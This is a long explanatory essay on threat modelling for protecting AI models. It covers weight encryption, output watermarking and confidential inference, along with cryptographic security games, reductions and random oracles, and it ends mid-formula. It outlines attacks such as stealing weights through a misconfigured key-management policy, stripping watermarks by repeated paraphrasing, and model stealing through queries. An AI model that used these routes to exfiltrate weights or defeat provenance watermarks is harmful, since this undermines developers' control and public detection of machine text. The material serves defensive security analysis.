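# Adversary models for certifying the protection of AI models: weight encryption, watermarking and confidential inference

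## What a security claim about a protected model says

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which a developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core intelligence. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. Inference is the use of a finished model. A computer combines an input, such as a customer's question, with the weights through a long series of arithmetic operations to produce an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run inference without paying for the training.

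Weight encryption scrambles the weights with a secret key, so that someone who copies the file from storage can't use it. This protects the developer against thieves and the company that stores the file. If the model has dangerous abilities, it also protects the public against them. Encryption doesn't protect the weights during ordinary inference, which needs them in readable form. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that methods for computing on encrypted numbers were not yet practical at the scale of AI inference.

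Confidential inference addresses that moment by hiding what passes through the computation from whoever runs the machine. It usually relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area meant to keep code and data from the operator. A system may hide prompts and answers to protect the customer, weights and architecture (the layout of the model's operations) to protect the developer, or both.

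To watermark a model's output, the developer changes how the model picks words or pixels so that the output carries a statistical pattern a detector can find. The watermark keeps nothing secret from the reader of the output. It helps developers, platforms, teachers and others who want to know whether a machine produced a text. The adversary is typically a user who has the output and wants to remove the pattern, or a forger who wants to add it to something the model didn't produce.

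The claims "the weights are encrypted", "the watermark is robust" and "your prompts are private" are incomplete because none of them names an attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences in machine learning, argues that a defence claim without a stated threat model is often either trivial or impossible to refute. It is trivial to refute if any attacker counts, since a thief who holds the key can decrypt the weights. But if the defender can dismiss each successful attack by saying the claim was never meant to cover that kind of attacker, it is impossible to refute.

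### The five parts of an adversary model

An adversary model is a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, resources and freedom to adapt. Papers divide this list differently. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* uses goals, knowledge and capabilities, while *Adversary-Augmented Simulation to evaluate fairness on HyperLedger Fabric* (2024), a paper about attacks on a blockchain platform, uses assumptions, goals and capabilities. For AI models, it is useful to split capabilities into access and resources, because defending against a well-resourced outsider requires different measures from defending against an insider with few resources.

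Consider a company that serves its model to paying customers from a data centre owned by another firm. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that each of the three parties (the company, its customers and the data-centre operator) treats the other two as possible attackers. Suppose the company claims that the operator cannot obtain the weights.

The operator's goal in this claim is to copy the weights. The claim doesn't cover whether the operator could learn the architecture, read customers' prompts, or train an imitation from the protected model's answers. It also doesn't define partial success, so the adversary model must specify whether an operator who recovers half the layers has succeeded.

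*Knowledge.* The operator knows what hardware it installed and has probably read the documentation of the protection. It does not know the decryption key.

Adversary models differ in how much access they give the attacker. A customer can send prompts and read answers. The operator owns the machines, and Cohere's *Security Model*, the documentation for its encrypted service, notes that without confidential computing an infrastructure provider can read anything in the host's memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic go further and assume an attacker who controls every machine, network and storage bucket outside the trusted execution environment (TEE).

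The attacker's *resources* are money, skill, computing power and time. An analyst can specify each one separately or name a capability class, meaning a group of attackers with similar means. Time is the easiest to get wrong. An operator who copies the encrypted file today can keep it until someone breaks the cipher or steals the key, an attack known as "harvest now, decrypt later". A security claim that is sound for the next two years may therefore not hold for the next twenty.

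An *adaptive* attacker knows the defence and chooses each step based on earlier results, rather than following a fixed plan. For example, an operator could watch the service for months, learn how it restarts after a failure, and attack during a restart.

A security claim that leaves out one part can be meaningless. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a company that encrypts its weights properly but keeps the key in the cloud provider's own key-management service. An attacker who takes over the company's administrator account locates the encrypted weights and their key, edits one access policy to gain permission to decrypt, and decrypts the weights without breaking the cipher. The company had assumed that an attacker would have access to the encrypted file, but hadn't accounted for one who could also change permissions.

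All five entries change when the claim is different. A customer who wants to pass off the model's essay as their own aims to produce a text that reads well and carries no detectable watermark. They may have read how the watermark works. They can see the model's outputs and perhaps query a detector, and their budget is a laptop and a second model for paraphrasing. They can keep rewriting until the detector no longer flags the essay, and strong encryption of the weights does not prevent any of this.

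### Security games and the attacker's advantage

Cryptographers make such descriptions precise with a security game, a formal contest whose rules define what the attacker may do and what counts as winning. The attacker gets access through oracles, which answer queries without revealing how they work. *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* (Bellare and Rogaway, 2005) gives an example of the kind of guarantee the field aims for, in which an attacker who uses at most t computing cycles breaks the scheme with probability at most t/2²⁰⁰. Even with 2¹⁰⁰ cycles, far more than anyone can run, the probability is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The bound holds for any method the rules allow, so nobody has to predict which one the attacker will use.

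The hard part is defining what counts as a win for the attacker. Bellare and Rogaway point out that no scheme can guarantee the attacker won't work out the message, because the attacker can always guess, and may know beforehand that the message is either "buy" or "sell". Protecting the message as a whole is also not enough if its first bit leaks. The standard answer is IND-CPA (indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack), which Bellare's lecture slides call a "master property" that covers all such leaks together.

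1. A referee draws a secret key and flips a fair coin to choose between two settings, Left and Right. The attacker learns neither the key nor the coin.
2. The attacker picks two messages of equal length, M₀ and M₁, and hands both to an encryption oracle.
3. In the Left setting the oracle returns an encryption of M₀, and in the Right setting an encryption of M₁.
4. The attacker repeats this as often as their resources allow, choosing each new pair after seeing the earlier results.
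5. The attacker announces "Left" or "Right", and wins if that matches the coin.

These steps specify all five parts of the adversary model. The attacker's goal is to name the setting. It knows the scheme but not the key, and it has access to encryption on request but not to decryption. Its resources are limited by the bounds on time and queries, and step 4 allows it to adapt.

Encryption does not normally hide the length of a message, so the IND-CPA game requires the two messages to be equally long and never tests whether a scheme hides length. A scheme can therefore satisfy IND-CPA even though the size of an encrypted weights file gives a fair estimate of the number of parameters.

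The game also rules out any cipher that always encrypts the same message in the same way. The attacker submits the pair (M, M) and then the pair (M, M′), with M′ different from M. If the two ciphertexts match, the setting is Left; if they differ, it is Right. The attacker wins every time without learning anything about the key. In practice, a developer who encrypted each layer of a model with such a cipher, under one key, would show an observer which layers had changed between versions.

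Random guessing wins half the time, so the winning probability alone is a poor measure of skill. The advantage corrects for this:

Adv = Pr(attacker says "Right" in the Right setting) − Pr(attacker says "Right" in the Left setting)

With a fair coin, the chance of a correct guess is ½ × Pr("Right" in Right) + ½ × (1 − Pr("Right" in Left)), which equals ½ + ½ × Adv. Rearranged:

Adv = 2 × Pr(correct guess) − 1

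An attacker who guesses correctly 75% of the time has an advantage of 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. On this convention a coin-flipper scores 0 and a perfect attacker scores 1. Other authors define advantage as the distance from one half, Pr(correct guess) − ½, and give the same attacker 0.25. Neither is wrong, but anyone who compares figures from two papers needs to check which one each paper uses. (An attacker who is right only 25% of the time scores −0.5 and should simply reverse their answers, which is why many definitions take the absolute value.)

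*A Tutorial Introduction to Lattice-Based Cryptography and Homomorphic Encryption* (Li, Ng and Purcell, 2022) gives the usual requirement for encryption, which is that every efficient attacker must win the security game with probability at most ½ plus a negligible amount. A quantity is negligible if, for every power c, it drops below 1/nᶜ once n is large enough. Here n is the security parameter, a number that the designer can raise to make attacks harder, roughly as one lengthens a key. The tutorial repeats a textbook example in which an attack runs for n³ minutes and succeeds with probability 2⁴⁰ × 2⁻ⁿ. At n = 40, the attack takes about 44 days and always succeeds. At n = 500, it takes about 237 years and succeeds with probability 2⁻⁴⁶⁰.

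### Proof by reduction

Nobody can test every possible attacker, so a proof has to cover them all indirectly. A reduction does this by assuming that a successful attacker exists and using it to solve another problem. If nobody can solve that problem, no such attacker can exist.

The study notes *Cryptography 3* give an example in which a predictor correctly predicts a hidden message's parity (whether it contains an odd or even number of 1s) from its ciphertext 75% of the time. To use this predictor in the Left/Right game, a player draws a random message M₀ and flips its last bit to make M₁, so that the two have opposite parities. The player submits the pair, passes the ciphertext to the predictor, and names the setting whose message has the predicted parity. The player wins whenever the predictor is right, which is 75% of the time, so the player's advantage is 0.5. A scheme that holds every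 efficient attacker to a negligible advantage therefore also hides parity, even though parity is not part of the definition. The same construction, with suitably chosen pairs, works for other partial leaks.

Reductions also link a scheme's security to the hardness of a mathematical problem. Li and colleagues describe an encryption scheme by the computer scientist Oded Regev. Its public key contains a random matrix A and a vector b = At + e, where t is secret and e is random noise. Without the noise, anyone could find t by solving linear equations. Regev showed that anyone who could recover t from A and b could also solve bounded distance decoding, the problem of finding the point of a high-dimensional grid that lies near a given point. Cryptographers believe this problem is hard but have not proved it, nor have they proved that the other problems underlying practical encryption are hard.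 A reduction therefore still requires trust, but in the hardness of a well-studied problem.

A reduction also covers only the attacks that the game models. Bellare and Rogaway assume that the parties keep their keys on machines the attacker cannot penetrate, and leave the protection of those machines to computer systems security. This assumption is reasonable for two people exchanging messages, but it fails in the data-centre case, where the attacker owns the machine. An IND-CPA proof for the company's cipher is good evidence that the file is confidential in storage, but no evidence that it stays confidential once a server decrypts it into memory. The game also leaves out software mistakes, and Boneh and Shoup (2016) warn in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* that a single specification or programming error can undo the most secure system.

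### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that a system should not require secrecy and should do no harm if it fell into enemy hands. In its modern form, the principle is that designers should assume the attacker knows the method completely and lacks only the key. Bellare and Rogaway argue that a resourceful attacker will probably learn the method anyway, because it sits in many programs and machines, and that outside experts cannot find the flaws in a design they have never seen. Government agencies still often keep their methods secret as an extra obstacle.

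Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design for confidential inference follows the principle that protection should not depend on anyone being ignorant of how it works. The program that loads and runs the model inside the TEE contains no secrets, because anyone could extract them by reverse engineering, and the parties can inspect its source code. The model's architecture stays hidden, but this is consistent with the principle because the company encrypts the architecture along with the weights, as data under a key.

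Kerckhoffs's principle specifies only one of the five parts, the attacker's knowledge. For a watermark, it means assuming that the attacker has read the paper describing the method. It does not imply that the attacker also has the detector, a million free queries or a government's budget. An analyst should assume any of these only if the setting justifies it, for example because the company publishes its detector or its likely opponents are states.

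### Idealised components and idealised attacker abilities

Security arguments often replace something real with a perfect version, and it matters a great deal whether the defender or the attacker gets it. An idealised component is a perfect substitute for a real part of the defence, such as a random oracle in place of a hash function. This usually favours the defender, because the substitute has none of the flaws an attacker might have used. An idealised attacker ability is a perfect tool given to the attacker, such as an oracle that judges text quality without error. This favours the attacker, because real attackers have to use something worse.

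People confuse the two partly because one adversary model can contain both. The best-known example is the model that Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao introduced in 1983 for analysing communication protocols. *Formal Verification of Permission Voucher* (2024) describes its attacker as controlling the whole network and able to intercept, block, replay and forge messages, but never able to break the cryptography. On most networks, assuming full control favours the attacker, while assuming unbreakable cryptography favours the defender.

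An operator controls the network inside its own data centre, so the assumption that the attacker has full network control is close to literally true there. But in formal verification of this kind the attacker has no power beyond the network, as *Adversary-Augmented Simulation for Fairness Evaluation and Defense in Hyperledger Fabric* (2025) observes, and analysts do not model injected code or side channels (leaks through timing, power use and the like). An operator with physical possession of the servers would try those routes first, and could steal the weights that way even if the protocol passed this analysis.

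Sometimes a security claim assumes that the entire implementation is correct. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the body that sets standards for the web, advises analysing a specification as if everyone had implemented it correctly, then adding significant threats from common implementation errors. Only the second step catches failures like one in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's list of risks, because the first assumes that every check works. In that example, a key server is supposed to release the decryption key only after checking attestation, which is signed hardware evidence of what software a TEE is running. If the server checks the signature incorrectly, an attacker can substitute a malicious program and receive the key.

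The two idealisations therefore lead to opposite mistakes. A defence may be accepted because a proof assumes a perfect component, even though the relevant attackers can break the defence, or rejected because an attack assumes a perfect ability that those attackers lack. Critics tend to object in both cases that the result "rests on unrealistic assumptions". This objection is of little use until readers know whether the result is a proof or an attack, and whether the assumption helped the defender or the attacker.

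## When a result against one attacker holds for another

Published results seldom concern exactly the attacker that a developer faces. A proof may cover an attacker with a thousand times the budget of any real customer, or a researcher may break a defence using access that no customer has. Whether the result also holds for the developer's attacker depends on which attacker is stronger, so applying it requires a definition of "stronger".

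### Ordering attackers

Attacker B is at least as strong as attacker A if B can carry out every attack that A can in the same security game. For example, if A may send a model 500 questions and B may send 50,000, B can do whatever A can by stopping after 500. The same holds if B has more money, time or knowledge, as long as B gives up nothing in exchange.

Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, set out the usual way to measure how badly a defence can fail. The insecurity of a scheme is the highest success probability that any attack within the attacker's limits reaches. B can choose from all of A's attacks and possibly others, and extra options cannot lower a maximum. Therefore:

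Insecurity against A ≤ Insecurity against B

B can use any attack that A can. So if no attack by B succeeds with probability above one in a million, no attack by A does either, and a protection that is secure against B is also secure against A. If A has an attack that works half the time, B can use it too, so B can break any protection that A can break.

Both converses are false. *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1998) compares attackers on systems where anyone can encrypt but only the holder of a private key can decrypt. The weakest attacker can only encrypt messages. A stronger one can also use a decryption oracle, which decrypts ciphertexts the attacker submits, but only until it receives the target, the ciphertext it has to break. The strongest can keep using the oracle after that, on any ciphertext except the target.

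A scheme that is secure against the weakest attacker, who can only encrypt, can be modified so that a stronger attacker breaks it. In the modified scheme, every genuine ciphertext starts with 0, and the decryption program outputs the private key when given a string that starts with 1. An attacker who can only encrypt cannot run that program, so the modified scheme is as secure against this attacker as the original. An attacker with a decryption oracle can get the key with a single query. Security against the weaker attacker therefore does not imply security against the stronger one, and the weaker attacker cannot use the stronger one's break.

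### The same game and the best attack

A result against a stronger attacker may not hold for a weaker one with a different goal. Bellare and colleagues study two goals: learning something about a hidden message, and turning its ciphertext into one for a related message, such as a number larger by one. They prove that a scheme can keep messages secret from an attacker who can request decryptions only before seeing the target ciphertext, yet let an attacker who can request none tamper with the ciphertext. A cipher that prevents the first attacker from reading a model's weights may therefore not prevent the second from changing them.

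Security goals with the same name can have different terms. For example, in a University of Illinois course exercise, two parties, P0 and P1, each hold a secret bit, and P1 should learn only whether both bits are 1. In the protocol, P0 sends its bit to P1, which works out the answer. If P1's bit is 0, the answer is 0 whatever P0 holds, so P1 should learn nothing about P0's bit, but P1 has already received it. The protocol is therefore insecure against a semi-honest party, which follows the protocol but tries to learn from everything it sees.

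Yet the protocol is secure, under the standard definition, against a malicious party, who may do anything. That definition compares the protocol with an ideal arrangement in which a trusted go-between collects both bits and announces the answer. A malicious P1 can give the go-between a 1 instead of its own bit, and the answer then equals P0's bit. Since P1 could learn the bit even in the ideal arrangement, the protocol leaks nothing extra. Hazay and Lindell (2010), in *A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security*, attribute the anomaly to a technicality and remove it by letting the semi-honest party change its input as well. Both kinds of party then face the same ideal arrangement, and security against a malicious party again implies security against a semi-honest one.

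The ordering also concerns the best attack available to each attacker, whereas a failed attack shows only that one method didn't work. Even if a tester gives B every advantage, a failed attack by B doesn't show that the defence is secure against B, so it doesn't show that the defence is secure against A either.

### Attackers that cannot be ranked

Many pairs of attackers can't be ranked by strength. A data centre operator can open a server and attach equipment to it, but may have little money and no staff with the right skills. A foreign intelligence service may have the money and the specialists but no physical access to the building. Neither can carry out all of the other's attacks, so security against one doesn't imply security against the other.

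A difference in when attackers can make queries can be enough to make them impossible to rank. Phan and Pointcheval (2004), in *On the Security Notions for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, count how many decryption queries an attacker may make before and after receiving the target ciphertext. They found that no number of later queries can make up for one missing earlier query, or the other way round. An attacker with one early query therefore can't be ranked against one with a million late queries, even though both have the same goal and the same kind of oracle.

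An analyst who has to consider both the operator and the intelligence service can study them separately or model one attacker with the abilities of both. A system that is secure against the combined attacker is also secure against each one alone. If the combined attacker succeeds, though, the analyst still doesn't know whether either could succeed alone, and has to assess how likely they are to work together.

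### How generous assumptions condemn sound defences

A generous assumption gives the attacker more than attackers in the intended setting have. It makes a security proof harder to find, though no less valid. But if this attacker breaks the scheme, reporting the result as a break by ordinary attackers is a mistake, because they may lack what the attack requires. For example, the dispute over whether strong watermarks are possible involves an attacker with a perfect judge of text quality.

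Bernstein and Lange show that cryptography's own standard definitions can do this. AES-128 is a widely used cipher with 2¹²⁸ possible keys, and cryptographers had conjectured that no attack does much better than trying keys one by one. In one very simple counterexample to this conjecture, the attacker obtains the encryptions of two fixed blocks, appends a fixed string s, hashes the result with MD5 and outputs the first bit. For a typical s, that bit is almost useless for distinguishing AES from a random permutation, but some strings happen to do better, and the attacker needs a very good one.

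They estimate that a random string gives an advantage of at least δ/2¹²⁸ with probability of about exp(−δ²/2¹²⁷). For an advantage of 2⁻⁶⁰, δ has to be 2⁶⁸, and the probability is exp(−512), or about one in 10²²². There are more than 10²²² strings of 740 bits, so a suitable one almost certainly exists. With it, the attack takes only two encryptions and one hash, and its advantage is far above what the conjecture allows for so little work. Nobody will ever find the string, because the search would take about 10²²² attempts, but the standard definition counts only the work of running an attack, not the work of finding it.

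Bernstein and Lange argue that, with more elaborate uses of free precomputation, attacks exist against AES-128 and three other standard systems that have a high chance of success and take considerably less than 2¹²⁸ time. But they also write that "users have nothing to worry about." They say a security definition must include every feasible attack, so that it doesn't clear weak systems, and exclude infeasible ones, so that cryptanalysts' failure to find a practical attack still supports a claim of security. They recommend counting the computation needed to find an attack, and measuring hardware use as chip area multiplied by time.

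### Attacker access in research and in practice

Published attacks on AI systems tend to assume generous access. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) compares what these attacks assume with what companies allow. Between April and July 2023, the researchers recruited 271 people who work with AI through social media, personal contacts and professional groups. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions, and 201 participants answered all of them. Each participant described one AI project, including whether third parties could access its training data, weights and outputs. The researchers then compared the answers with existing surveys of six kinds of attack.

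Third parties could both query the model and see its outputs in 32.8% of cases, and had no access in 25.1%. They could not access the weights in 75.5% of cases, and the weights were public in 7.7%. The assumed level of access matters greatly for evasion attacks, which alter an input so that the model misjudges it. Only 4.1% of participants gave third parties both the weights and the ability to submit inputs, which the version of the attack that assumes the most access requires. The share rose to 34.6% when the weights were not required.

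The study also compared the number of queries third parties could make with the number the published attacks needed. The table shows this comparison for model stealing, in which an attacker trains a copy of a model on that model's answers.

| Queries | Participants who allow this many | Model-stealing papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | about 15.5% | 5 |
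| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 10 |
| Unlimited | about 15.5% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most companies either allow very few queries or set no limit. Only 12.2% of participants reported limits in the middle ranges, where 25 of the 40 papers fall. There is a similar gap in research on poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training data to make the model worse. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers, the attacker altered 10–30% of the data. Grosse and colleagues estimate that at most 10.7% of participants take that share of their data from public sources, where an outsider could tamper with it.

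An attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems with no query limit, so the middle-range attacks apply to more than 12.2% of systems. Grosse and colleagues use the same reasoning to calculate that an evasion attack needing fewer than 100 queries could target between 28.8% and 44.4% of the systems in their sample. The lower figure counts systems that allow at least 100 queries, and the upper one adds those that allow fewer, some of which may allow too few for the attack.

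These percentages are a poor guide to today's large language models. The answers date from 2023, and the researchers left out people who only used services such as ChatGPT. More than half of the participants worked with inputs of between 10 and 1,000 features, which is tiny for a language model. The study also counted clients, like employees, as people inside the company, so its third-party figures exclude both groups. Participants reported only the access they knew about, so the true exposure may be higher. The study is better evidence that researchers often choose query budgets without checking them against any deployment. Grosse and colleagues still want companies to defend against all six kinds of attack, since each fits some of the systems they found.

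### How strong attackers hide weak defences

A weak defence can also pass when the analyst assumes a stronger attacker, even though security against a stronger attacker is supposed to cover the weaker one. This happens when the assumed attacker isn't actually stronger, when the analyst measures something other than the attacker's success, or when the test misses the attacker's best attack.

When an attacker is very powerful in one respect, readers can overlook what the model excludes. Dolev and Yao's attacker, for example, controls the whole network but has no side channels. In *A "proof-reading" of some issues in cryptography*, Damgård points out a similar gap in the model of an attacker who keeps access to the decryption oracle throughout. That model assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the decryption algorithm's internal state, but someone who can measure radiation from the equipment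 may learn part of it. A claim about confidential inference can have the same gap if it gives the attacker control of all the software on the machine but excludes physical attacks on the chip.

Damgård's other example is an attacker who records encrypted traffic between many machines, breaks into one, reads its private key and messages, and uses them to choose the next machine to break into. Standard definitions concern a single key pair whose private key the attacker never gets. Damgård knew of no proof that ordinary encryption limits this attacker to the messages sent to the machines it broke into, although that seems obvious, and knew of no attack that reveals more. A company that gives each inference server its own key faces the same uncertainty if an intruder can move from one server to the next.

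The black-box baseline, which is what an attacker learns from the model's answers alone when the weights are fully hidden, can also mislead. Suppose a company encrypts only some of a model's layers to save computing time. A thief copies the readable layers and uses the model's answers to train replacements for the others. To measure how much the readable layers give away, a tester compares this copy with one made from answers alone. The numbers here are invented for illustration, and accuracy is the share of test questions that the copy gets right.

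| Queries allowed | Accuracy with the exposed weights | Accuracy from answers alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 55% | 25% | 30 points |
| 50,000 | 60% | 58% | 2 points |

With 500 queries, the defence looks bad because the exposed weights more than double the copy's accuracy. With 50,000, it looks harmless even though the same layers are exposed, because the attacker can learn almost as much from queries alone. The larger budget gives higher accuracy in each column, so the ordering of attackers still holds there. It doesn't hold for the difference between the columns, which can shrink as the attacker gets stronger. Similarly, the malicious party in the two-bit protocol could learn so much in the ideal arrangement that the protocol's leak no longer counted.

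If the company limits each customer to 500 queries, a tester who tries only 50,000 will wrongly clear the defence. With 500 queries, the thief's copy reaches 55% accuracy, close to the 58% that someone without the weights reaches with 50,000. If customers can send 50,000 queries, the small difference between the two attackers is correct, but an attacker can still build a 58% copy from the answers alone. Testers should publish the accuracies with and without the weights at each realistic budget. Testers of real models with partly hidden weights face the same choice of budget.

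Finally, a tester may grant an ability and then use it poorly. Suppose that, in the same invented example, the tester allows 50,000 queries, spends them all on random strings of characters, and gets a copy that is 20% accurate even with the exposed weights. The low accuracy reflects the tester's choice of queries, not the strength of the defence, because an attacker with 500 queries reached 55% and the best attack with 50,000 can do at least as well. Comparing the two results takes little effort, but it is possible only if someone has also run the weaker attack.

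### The case for assuming the worst

Many cryptographers would defend generous assumptions about an attacker's abilities because nobody can list all future attacks. Damgård points out that a design may seem reasonable only against the attacks its designer can imagine, and that people often use systems in settings the designer never expected. An attacker model that looks too generous today may turn out to be accurate.

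Bellare and colleagues concede that a decryption oracle can seem artificial, because it's hard to see how an attacker could get every message decrypted except the one it wants. But they note that something very like this happens when two computers use encryption to agree on a session key. A designer who had dismissed decryption oracles as unrealistic would also have approved an older version of PKCS #1, a popular standard for RSA encryption that the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher broke in 1998. As Damgård explains, error messages from the decryption program gave away information that an attacker could exploit.

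A similar argument applies against relying on the access that companies allow today. Grosse and colleagues note that a company without a query limit could easily add one, and they advise against basing security assessments on settings that can change. A company could also raise its limit, for example from 500 queries this year to 50,000 next year.

These are good reasons to prove security against a strong attacker where that is practical, but much weaker reasons to reject a defence because a strong attacker breaks it, since the alternative may be a slower system or no protection at all. The slowdown can be considerable. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, a paper on computations that several parties carry out together, notes that very few efficient protocols withstand malicious parties, although researchers had shown many years earlier that protocols could withstand them. It proposes an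 attacker between semi-honest and malicious, who is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught. This model makes sense for companies that could lose contracts or their reputations, and much less for an anonymous thief.

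## Random oracles and other idealised components, and how to choose one

Idealised components can make the modelled attacker too weak, because a proof that treats a component as perfect leaves out attacks on its inner workings. Generous assumptions about the attacker have the opposite effect.

### Five idealised components

A hash function is a short public program that turns a string of any length into a random-looking string of fixed length. SHA-256, for example, outputs 256 bits. A *random oracle* replaces the hash function with a truly random one. *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, 1998) defines it as a single function, drawn uniformly from all possible functions, that every party can query, including the attacker. It works like a clerk who flips 256 coins whenever someone asks about a new string, writes down the result, and gives the same answer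 to anyone who asks again. Because the attacker can only query the function, the definition excludes every attack that uses the hash's program. For example, an ordinary computer can find two strings with the same MD5 hash in seconds, but finding two that match under a random oracle of the same output length would take about 2⁶⁴ queries.

An *ideal cipher* replaces a block cipher such as AES, which scrambles 128-bit blocks under a key. For each key, the ideal cipher is an independent random one-to-one mapping from blocks to blocks, and anyone may use it to encrypt or decrypt any block under any key. This model excludes attacks on the real cipher's internal rounds, attacks that exploit relations between keys, and any input that isn't a block of bits.

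Many public-key schemes work in a group, a set whose elements combine by a fixed rule, such as multiplying two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a large prime. Their security depends on how hard it is to find x from g and gˣ. A *generic group* replaces the elements with random labels and gives the attacker an oracle that combines them. This excludes attacks that use the way elements are written. For remainders modulo a prime, such attacks are much faster than anything possible in a generic group, because an attacker can try to factor the elements as integers. For well-chosen elliptic curves, no comparably fast attack is known, so the generic group models them more accurately.

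An *ideal functionality* is a trusted party that collects everyone's inputs, computes the task perfectly and gives each party only its own result, like the go-between in the two-bit example. It replaces a protocol or a device, as when a proof treats a confidential-computing chip as a trusted party. An attacker in this model can't learn anything from messages, memory or timing. Cryptographers often use an ideal functionality as a target and prove that a real protocol reveals nothing more than it would. It is an idealised component only when the proof assumes that the real protocol or device already behaves this way.

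Obfuscation rewrites a program so that people who run it can't work out how it operates. A company might use it to publish a watermark detector without revealing the key inside. *Ideal obfuscation* assumes that an attacker who holds the obfuscated program can only give it inputs and see its outputs. This excludes attacks that read the code, change it or run it one step at a time. Cryptographers have known since 2001 that no method can achieve this for every program.

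### What a random oracle adds to a proof

A reduction runs a supposed attacker to solve a hard problem. In a proof with a random oracle, the reduction also answers the attacker's oracle queries, so it receives every query and can choose the answers as long as they look random.

To see why the questions help, take a one-to-one function f that anyone can compute but only the holder of a private key can reverse. To encrypt a message M, the sender picks a random r and sends two values, f(r) and G(r) ⊕ M. Here G is a random oracle, and ⊕ (XOR) compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. Until the attacker asks for G(r), that value is completely random to them and hides M perfectly. An attacker who never asks can only guess, so in the Left/Right game:

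Pr(correct guess) ≤ Pr(asks for r) + ½ × (1 − Pr(asks for r))

The advantage, 2 × Pr(correct guess) − 1, is therefore at most Pr(asks for r). An attacker with an advantage of 0.5 must ask for r at least half the time. The reduction is given f(r) and must find r, so it applies f to each of the attacker's questions and checks whether the result equals f(r). At least half the time it finds r, and so reverses f without the private key. If G were SHA-256, the attacker would compute the hashes on their own machine, and the reduction would have no questions to check.

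Choosing the oracle's answers helps in security proofs for digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check. Suppose the signature on a message M is the value s for which f(s) equals H(M), where H is a random oracle. The reduction has to supply signatures without the private key, so it picks s at random first and then sets H(M) to f(s), which looks as random as any other answer. For one question chosen at random, it instead sets H(M) to y, the value it has to reverse. If the attacker forges a signature on that message, the forgery is the solution. An attacker who asks a million questions and forges half the time therefore lets the reduction reverse f about once in two million attempts. A reduction can't do this with SHA-256, because its outputs are already fixed.

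The link to the hard problem therefore weakens once a real hash function replaces the oracle. Canetti and colleagues consider a scheme with a random-oracle proof based on the Diffie-Hellman problem, a standard hard problem in groups. The Diffie-Hellman problem could still be hard even if someone broke every implementation of the scheme.

### A scheme that fails with every hash function

Bellare and Rogaway set out the random-oracle method in 1993 and warned that a proof using it doesn't guarantee the security of an implementation. Many cryptographers still believed that such a proof ruled out structural flaws, so that any attack would have to exploit a weakness in the particular hash function. Canetti and colleagues refuted this by constructing a signature scheme that is secure with a random oracle but insecure with any published hash function.

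A scheme that fails with one fixed hash function f is easy to build. The signer reveals the private key whenever the oracle's answer to a message m equals f(m). The two almost never match with a random oracle, but they always match if f replaces the oracle. Users could avoid this problem by drawing the hash function at random from a large family during setup and publishing a string s, called the seed, that identifies the function fₛ they drew.

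The first step defeats any single function family. The signer treats each message m as a seed, computes fₘ(m), and reveals the private key if the oracle's answer to m is the same. Only one answer per message reveals the key, so with 256-bit answers, an attacker who tries 2³⁰ messages (about a billion) succeeds with probability at most 2⁻²²⁶. But when fₛ replaces the oracle, the attacker can submit the public seed s as the message. Both values are then fₛ(s), so the signer reveals the key.

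Users could still switch to another family, so the second step covers all families at once. The message now contains a seed s and a number i, which picks a program from a list of all possible programs. The signer runs program i with seed s on the message and compares the result with the oracle's answer. Any hash function the users choose has a program on the list, and the attacker submits that program's number. But programs on the list can be slow, so the signer has to allow about n^(log n) steps for an input of length n. For n = 1,024 and base-2 logarithms, that is 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

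In the third step, the attacker does this work. The message also includes a short proof that program i predicts the oracle's answer, and the signer only checks the proof. The proofs use a design by the cryptographer Silvio Micali, in which checking time grows far more slowly than the program's running time, and the time to write a proof depends on how long the program actually takes. With a random oracle, nobody can find a program that predicts the answer, and false proofs almost never pass. When a published hash function replaces the oracle, the attacker submits the function's own program with a valid proof that it predicts the answer, and the signer again outputs the private key. A similar modification makes a public-key encryption scheme reveal its decryption key.

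The attack works because a hash function, unlike a random oracle, has a description short enough to submit as input. Canetti and colleagues show that limiting the input length doesn't remove the problem if the description is still clearly shorter than an input and its output together. They leave open whether some functions are safe when the total length of all inputs and outputs is limited in advance.

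Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi call their schemes "unnatural" and don't suggest that existing ones fail, but the same modification works for almost any cryptographic application. They disagree about what follows. Canetti concludes that the random oracle is a bad abstraction for analysing security. Goldreich accepts it as a sanity check that can expose bad designs but can't show that a design is good, and in the paper he advises against publishing random-oracle proofs while people misread them. Halevi would rather see standards built on schemes with these proofs than on schemes with no proof. He adds that the longer schemes with random-oracle proofs go without a published attack, the less likely their apparent success is to be an illusion.

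### Whether natural schemes can fail too

*An Uninstantiable Random-Oracle-Model Scheme for a Hybrid-Encryption Problem* (Bellare, Boldyreva and Palacio, 2004) gives an example much closer to the schemes cryptographers actually design. It concerns the most common use of public-key encryption, in which the sender encrypts a random session key K with the receiver's public key, then encrypts the messages under K with a faster cipher. The public-key part should be safe to combine with any secure cipher.

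Their scheme, Hash ElGamal, has a public key X = gˣ and two random oracles, G and H. It encrypts K as:

(g^H(K), G(X^H(K)) ⊕ K)

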